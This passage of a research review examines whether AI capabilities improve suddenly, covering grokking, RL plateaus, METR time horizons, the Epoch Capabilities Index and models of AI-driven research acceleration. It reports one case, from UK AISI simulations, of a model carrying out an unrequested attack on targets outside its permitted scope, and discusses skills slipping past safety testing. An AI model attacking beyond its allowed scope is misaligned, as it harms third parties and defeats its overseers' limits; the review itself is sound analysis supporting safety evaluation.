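Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the bottleneck in such transitions. They studied public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten seeds, and tested skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for most of the time before the skill appeared, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The timing of this rise varied greatly from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

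They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. This produced most of the gain. The rest of the network was evidently almost ready to perform the task but lacked the right attention patterns. That is strong evidence for an overhang within a single skill.

An artificial task gave a similar result. A network received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the originals. It normally learned in sudden steps, but when the researchers pushed its attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once. They could do this only because they had designed the task and so knew the correct pattern.

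### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Sceptics argue that it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, a developer could find a skill before this training by letting the model try a problem many times.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where this check failed. They invented puzzles that required writing a program, in a new programming language, to sort robots by the sequence of colours on a tape. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave it partial credit for each test case its program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 training steps,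 it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The failed attempts don't prove that the original model had no ability. If it had one chance in 20,000 of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it would fail all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test puzzles about half the time. But safety testers who stopped there would have reported the skill as absent.

Partial credit gave some warning of the sudden improvement, and the rare successes during the long plateau could have done so too. Each training step included 768 attempts, so a success rate just below 1% would produce about seven complete solutions per step. A developer counting them would know that the model could sometimes solve the task, but not whether it would learn to do so reliably. Developers can detect either sign only if someone has written a test for the skill, which is easier in this kind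 of training than in ordinary training because developers choose the tasks they reward.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for a pattern like this. When training mixes tasks of very different lengths, a model masters the short ones first and earns almost no reward on the longer ones. Training on the short tasks keeps improving the model's internal features even after its scores on them stop rising. Once the model begins to succeed on the longer tasks, its reward climbs within a few rounds of training. A model can therefore be learning while its score is flat, even if the training method stays the same. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including a large gap in difficulty between the tasks.

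### From one skill to many

These experiments make it hard to claim that neural networks trained by gradient descent always gain abilities gradually. They are much weaker support for the sharp left turn, which requires many skills to improve together. Most of them test a single narrow skill, such as clock arithmetic or copying a sequence, often in a very small network. GPT-3 has more than 400,000 times as many parameters as the network in which Power and colleagues first saw grokking.

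Two of the transitions did affect many tasks at once. Learning the multiple-choice format can raise scores in dozens of subjects, but it adds no knowledge of them. In-context learning is a better example of a broad gain in ability because it helps with tasks as different as translation and arithmetic. But it appears so early in training that the model has few other skills for it to unlock. A similarly general skill that appeared late in training, when the model already knew a lot, would be much closer to what Soares describes.

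A sudden gain can also be narrow. Sun and colleagues tested models on a separate set of programming problems about bouncing balls. The models could extend what they had learned to harder versions and combine skills they had practised separately, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a new kind of solution. In the artificial task that Baherwani and colleagues designed, the network learned the 16 rules at different times, even though they were closely related, and the order changed with the random seed.

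## Measured progress of released AI models

Testers can also look for sudden changes in finished commercial models, but with much less control. They can't rerun the training of a leading model from hundreds of seeds, so they work with a few dozen models and a handful of scores for each. In a study from April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in this kind of data and found both a jump and a steeper slope on three of four measures.

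### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: the single straight line, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that could bend once, and five smoothly accelerating curves, the fastest of which was a hyperbola. Only the separate lines allowed for a jump.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still be wrong, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, compared its predictions with the scores of models released over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. The pair of lines that forecast best still couldn't have helped anyone foresee the jump, because the second line couldn't be drawn until several reasoning models existed.

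The three measures on which progress sped up were METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. All three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of problems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that software can't check.

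A single straight line fit the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, best. It is also a programming test, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a bend.

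If models sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers could train directly, the kink is real but is little evidence about whether abilities spread far beyond training, as they do in Soares's scenario.

### METR's time horizons

METR times people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, it fits the curve

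*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because a task of that length gives a chance of exactly 50%.

On METR's original tasks, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found faster doubling later in that period. METR (2026) then added more long tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell to 89 days. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a doubling time of four months since mid-2024.

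| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, METR's original tasks | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024, Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025, Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Since 2024, METR's larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Since mid-2024, Wiblin | 4 months | 8-fold |

Every later estimate shows faster growth than the first, so the trend has steepened, either suddenly or gradually. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes, so the amount of steepening depends partly on that choice. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

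There is less sign of a jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about three hours that month, and he found no very large jumps on the way. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a jump in February 2026, when its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, twice the estimate for a model released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

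The estimate was so uncertain because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A smooth rise to 20 hours and a jump to 200 hours would both have appeared on its chart as "at least 16 hours", so the best-known record of AI progress could no longer show a sharp left turn in the skills it covered.

In November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks and some that need judgement, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on judgement than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of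 them useful. Such a result can hide gradual improvement, as can marking sums only right or wrong.

### What a doubling measures

The time horizon has a natural unit, human time, but doublings may not all require the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

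This probably makes the kink sharper. The leading models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1, which had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. That rise may have needed only a modest gain in ability. The doublings since then have been faster, even though each one is harder to achieve.

The figure also depends on what counts as a task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because software scores them, no other agents are involved and few of them punish mistakes. Wiblin adds that METR times people who are new to the code, and that someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that, at the task length where a model's overall success rate is 50%, the model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another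 third and never completes the rest.

Horizons are far longer on tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are roughly 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and that they had reached between a month and several years of human work by March 2026. The AI can write its own tests and fix whatever fails, so an early mistake rarely ruins the job. Once an AI recovers from errors well enough, each doubling of its horizon should be easier than the last, and Redwood Research thinks this has already begun for such tasks.

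Progress looks much less dramatic on real tasks inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough because he extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the ECI rather than using METR's own measurements. They still show that an AI can be well ahead of the trend on benchmarks while being well behind it on real work.

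OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in its latest figures, up from 23% in March 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The two figures alone don't show whether the rate jumped in one month or rose a little each month.

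### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has no ceiling of this kind yet, because Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The scores below come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
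| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column seems to show progress still speeding up, but it relies on single models, and an error of one point in GPT-5's score would change the middle rate by 1.5 points a year. Epoch fitted a trend to the leading models since September 2024 and found a steady rise of 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The public record therefore shows one speedup, around the arrival of reasoning models, and no clear second one.

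The ECI agrees quite well with METR's chart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

Wiblin describes the ECI as a blend of about 40 tests. A jump in one test hardly moves the index, just as a language model's average loss hides the sudden learning of a single skill. A jump across most of the tests at once would be visible, and the index has had none clearly above its trend since 2024. It can't detect jumps in skills that the tests leave out. In November 2026, Hong tried the two models at the top of the index on real work from Epoch's office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Neither met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

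### A jump that may have been a kink

Anthropic keeps a version of the ECI for its own models. After two years of steady progress on it, Claude Mythos Preview showed an unusually large gain, which Wiblin describes as six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, Anthropic's models seemed to return to their old rate, which would make the gain a jump. Mythos was reportedly about five times as large as earlier Claude models, and Wiblin suggests that Anthropic may just have trained a model of that size ahead of schedule. Further jumps could then follow every year or two, whenever a company can afford a much larger model.

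In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data that included three unreleased models, all better than anything on sale. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. But with the unreleased models included, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the trend line became about twice as steep around October 2025, which looks like a kink.

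Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the increase at 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was more cautious, ranging from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam adds that much of the speed-up in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leaders, which would explain why the industry-wide index shows no similar speed-up.

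Outsiders who see only released models can miss evidence about the rate of progress. In this case, they had good reason in July to think that the rate had returned to normal, but they did not know about the unreleased models whose scores suggested otherwise.

### Hacking tasks and unfamiliar games

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents carry out hacking tasks on their own. Its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that the newest models were above the trend measured since 2024. It is too early to tell whether that is a one-time jump, a shift to a faster steady rate, or smooth acceleration. Hacking also suits current training because software can usually confirm that an attack worked. Redwood Research attributes part of AI's skill at hacking to its large store of specialist knowledge.

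AISI later compared two OpenAI models in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its permitted scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect both ability and willingness, so greater willingness alone could explain the rise.

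Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in 2026. People can solve all of the benchmark's unfamiliar environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% around the launch in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software.

If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 by July and 1.7 by September, doubling roughly every three weeks in both periods. On a chart of percentages, the same scores look like a jump from nothing. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but their scores can be explained without a sudden break. The test was also new and very hard, which can hide earlier progress.

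The same test did show one clear jump, when software with OpenAI's features for managing context raised Astra's score to 99.9% without any change to the model. Shah and colleagues fear that this kind of gain could come after a model's safety tests.

### Two S-curves that look like an exponential

A steady exponential can also hide a series of separate inventions. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that a model's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning:

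*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

Both *b* and *r* follow S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. Only reasoning models have the *r* term. Suppose that basic ability (*b*) doubles in each of three years and then stops growing, while the contribution of reasoning (*r*) doubles in each of the next three. The horizon then doubles every year for six years, and its curve doesn't show the switch from one source of growth to the other. In the seventh year, growth stops unless somebody invents another source.

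In this model's fit to METR's data, basic ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so improvement in reasoning after June 2026 could at most double the horizon.

They call this a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They tested the model on the same 15 AI systems they had used to fit it, and it has more parameters than METR's exponential, which makes a good fit easier. A plain S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 fitted even better, but it has since failed badly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, near that midpoint, so the curve could hardly have risen above six hours. METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more the following spring.

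The two-part version held up longer, but METR's November results also count against it, because they show continued exponential growth on tasks that software can check. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect. Either way, if growth has depended on new inventions arriving in time, anyone who extends the line is assuming that they will keep arriving. The multiplication also resembles a mild capability overhang, since a good method of reasoning adds more to a model that already knows a lot.

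### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) ask how AI progress spreads across ordinary work and describe two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then does the same on longer ones. In a rising tide, it improves on short and long tasks together.

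Researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations, keeping those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of the tasks and gave them to 41 models. People with experience of the work gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, and the models reached that level 60% of the time.

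Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length reduced the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.27. The same calculation on METR's data gave a reduction of 1.08. The table applies both reductions to a hypothetical model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the slope in METR's data |
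|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

Newer models were better by about the same amount at every task length, and the gains were broadly similar across most kinds of job. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is a rising tide. They tested whether errors in workers' time estimates could have flattened the curve, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole difference from METR's results. They think the type of task is a more likely explanation, since METR's software problems tend to have one correct result.

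The slope also affects how fast progress appears to be. On the MIT tasks, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's figures, yet success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. With a slope as steep as in METR's data, the same improvement in log-odds would double the horizon only about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

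Their result concerns how progress is spread across tasks, so it doesn't rule out progress that is slow for years and then speeds up on all tasks together. Their main calculation assumes a constant rate of improvement. Separate estimates for each quarter fit that assumption, but they cover only the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The broad gains lend some support to Krakovna's optional claim that abilities in different domains improve at the same time, though the gains were not sudden.

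The data also predate the agents that impressed many programmers in December 2025. Models had to answer self-contained prompts in at most 700 words, so the study couldn't measure what they can do when they open files, run programs and correct their own work.

Later results on similar work suggest a faster pace. OpenAI's GDPval test uses well-defined tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the earlier results and AI systems graded the later ones, so the change of judges may explain part of the rise. Even so, these results are a reason not to extend the MIT trend to 2030, which Mertens and colleagues do to project success rates of 88–97%.

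### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress would differ, and settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance of this happening by 2025 and reported that Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

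In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year. Yudkowsky won because he had given gold higher odds than Christiano had, but the result should change few minds. Yudkowsky had thought gold twice as likely, so someone who had trusted the two men equally beforehand should now give his view a probability of about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have given Christiano's view only about 52%.

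Even that overstates what the bet shows about sudden progress, because both men thought gold was unlikely. Someone who expected smooth but very fast improvement could have given it better odds than either of them did. The rise in scores wasn't especially abrupt. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of that year's gold threshold, though people had to translate the problems into formal language for them and some solutions took up to three days. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contest's time limit, an advance that medals and points don't measure.

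## Models of AI speeding up AI research

AI progress could also speed up if AI systems do AI research and the results make them better at it, a process with no precedent in human evolution. Soares's scenario doesn't depend on this process, but he and Pope both accept it as possible. The process doesn't require a hidden core of intelligence or a missing skill. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) stress that their case relies on ordinary software improvements feeding back into research, without any sudden jump in ability.

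A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, assuming the number of computer chips stays fixed. Software here includes training methods, network designs, data and the programs that let a model use tools. The actual supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would make acceleration easier.

Many people call AI speeding up AI research "recursive self-improvement", but some use the term for any such feedback and others only for a process that no longer needs humans. Weak feedback already exists, since AI companies use their own models to write code. The shape of the capability curve depends on how strong the feedback is.

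### How one number decides the outcome

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but people and machines tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Eth and Davidson combine these opposing effects in a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If *r* is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 1/1.25, or 0.8, doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Each doubling therefore takes 1.74 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 1.74/2, or 0.87, times as long. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

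The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Same length | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 |

In the first year, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. In the third year, efficiency grows about 47-fold if *r* is 1.25 but only about twofold if *r* is 0.8. The fastest curve is smooth, but someone with only one noisy reading a year could easily draw it as two straight lines with a kink between them.

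Research can also accelerate before it is fully automated. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI can do 95% of research tasks, people can spend all their time on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort. By the same arithmetic, going from 10% to 20% automation gives the remaining tasks only an eighth more human effort, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Steady progress in automation could therefore speed up research only slightly for years, then much more as automation nears completion.

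When *r* is above one, the doubling times add up to a finite total. In the example they come to about 46 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Roodman's curve for world output has the same flaw. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call this pattern hyperbolic growth. They note that growth in finite natural systems typically slows long before the infinite point, and the curve becomes S-shaped. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

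An explosion that ends early could still be enormous. In the same example, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 35 months. A "fizzle", in which *r* is below one, could also be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. A value of *r* below one doesn't guarantee that developers would have time to test each new system.

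### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for research done entirely by AI, so researchers estimate it from human research. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of people publishing in the field as a measure of effort and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic problem.

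Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates of *r* upwards, because improvements to finished models multiply the gains from better training and because measures of efficiency leave out new abilities. They think each of these could double *r*, and their best guess is a value from about 1 to 4. The adjustments matter a lot because the range for image recognition extends from below one to above it. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, since the average author may have become more or less productive.

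Davidson and Houlden followed this up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* with a more detailed model that also includes the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compares his own later estimate with these two and with results from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill. The last column below applies the formula for doubling times to each central estimate.

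| Estimate | Based on | *r* | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | From the same length to 41% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
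| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above one, but most of the ranges include values below it. Also, *r* can be above one while growth accelerates only slowly. If *r* were 1.07 and the first doubling took six months, the simple model would take more than 11 years to reach infinity, and progress would look like ordinary exponential growth for most of that time.

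### Better researchers or more of them

Tadepalli objects that models of this kind treat many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

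In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks people do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion can happen even if AI never does every research task, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. But if ideas become harder to find fast enough, even full automation won't cause one. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

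Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to humans. He attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra computing power, which his scenario rules out.

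An explosion requires the return on each kind of progress to exceed one. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate barely exceeds one because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data come from a period when humans did most of the research.

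The 49% depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold, so better data could change the forecast a lot.

His capability figure looks more reliable, but it depends on how well METR's tasks, which are mostly software jobs that a program can check, represent AI research. His result is affected by the horizon's growth rate, not its level. If horizons on real research tasks doubled every 15 months, rather than about every four as he assumes, the return on capability would fall to about one.

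### The strength of today's feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to calculate how much better AI must speed up research for the feedback loop between them to sustain itself. It estimates that research inputs and training efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so multiplying research effort by some factor multiplies efficiency by about the same factor. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, an increase of about 15% per point.

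They then compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and staff time is only one input to research.

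But the gain per point could have risen recently, which the average would not show. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine or ten points, today's feedback would already be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough.

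In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is therefore some evidence that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but poor evidence about how close it is to doing so.

### Bottlenecks

The most serious objection to these models is that AIs doing research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them may have to wait to run experiments. Tadepalli leaves out this limit and the computing power needed for training, so his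 49% figure assumes that neither stops progress.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training need. If an experiment needs half as many chips as it did last year, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments. They add that months-long training runs could also become shorter as methods improve. Whether this is enough depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

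The reply is weaker if discoveries help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the level of algorithms and *T* is the available training computing power. Better algorithms then help only until *A* matches *T*. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing. But developers may have found methods that suit large models simply because they were building large models. If chips were scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

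AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. The robot picks those quickly, but people have to pick the rest. A similar limit applies if training costs are split equally between two parts and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only 50%.

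Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI improves the part it is good at, then returns to roughly its old pace. If progress were measured only occasionally, this would look like a jump. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in the near term in narrow fields where software can check results, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader economy. Soares's scenario needs broad acceleration, but a narrow system might produce it by discovering a more general way of learning.

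### What companies and outside testers have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The amount of code added doesn't directly measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues also report a test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

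Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. It sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks are in the 26%.

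That is a very fast rise, but its effect on the pace of research could still be modest. Claude does this work under human supervision. Even if it needed none, and staff moved all their time to the other 74%, those tasks would get only about 35% more human effort. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, which may partly explain why staff reported a much larger, fourfold gain. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains from AI at between 1.4-fold and twofold.

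The clearest change at OpenAI is how much researchers use agents. The median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart from a company report reproduced by Willison (2026). He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries. The agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

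Independent trials have found smaller contributions from AI. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave the models the optimised code and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%, but the models contributed little. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but an AI would have to keep finding improvements after that to sustain an intelligence explosion.

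The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a different weakness. They could do the engineering but could not reach results that the scientists accepted. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, fit this pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these reports show AI beating people given 8 to 40 hours on problems with a clear score to improve, but often failing at complex debugging.

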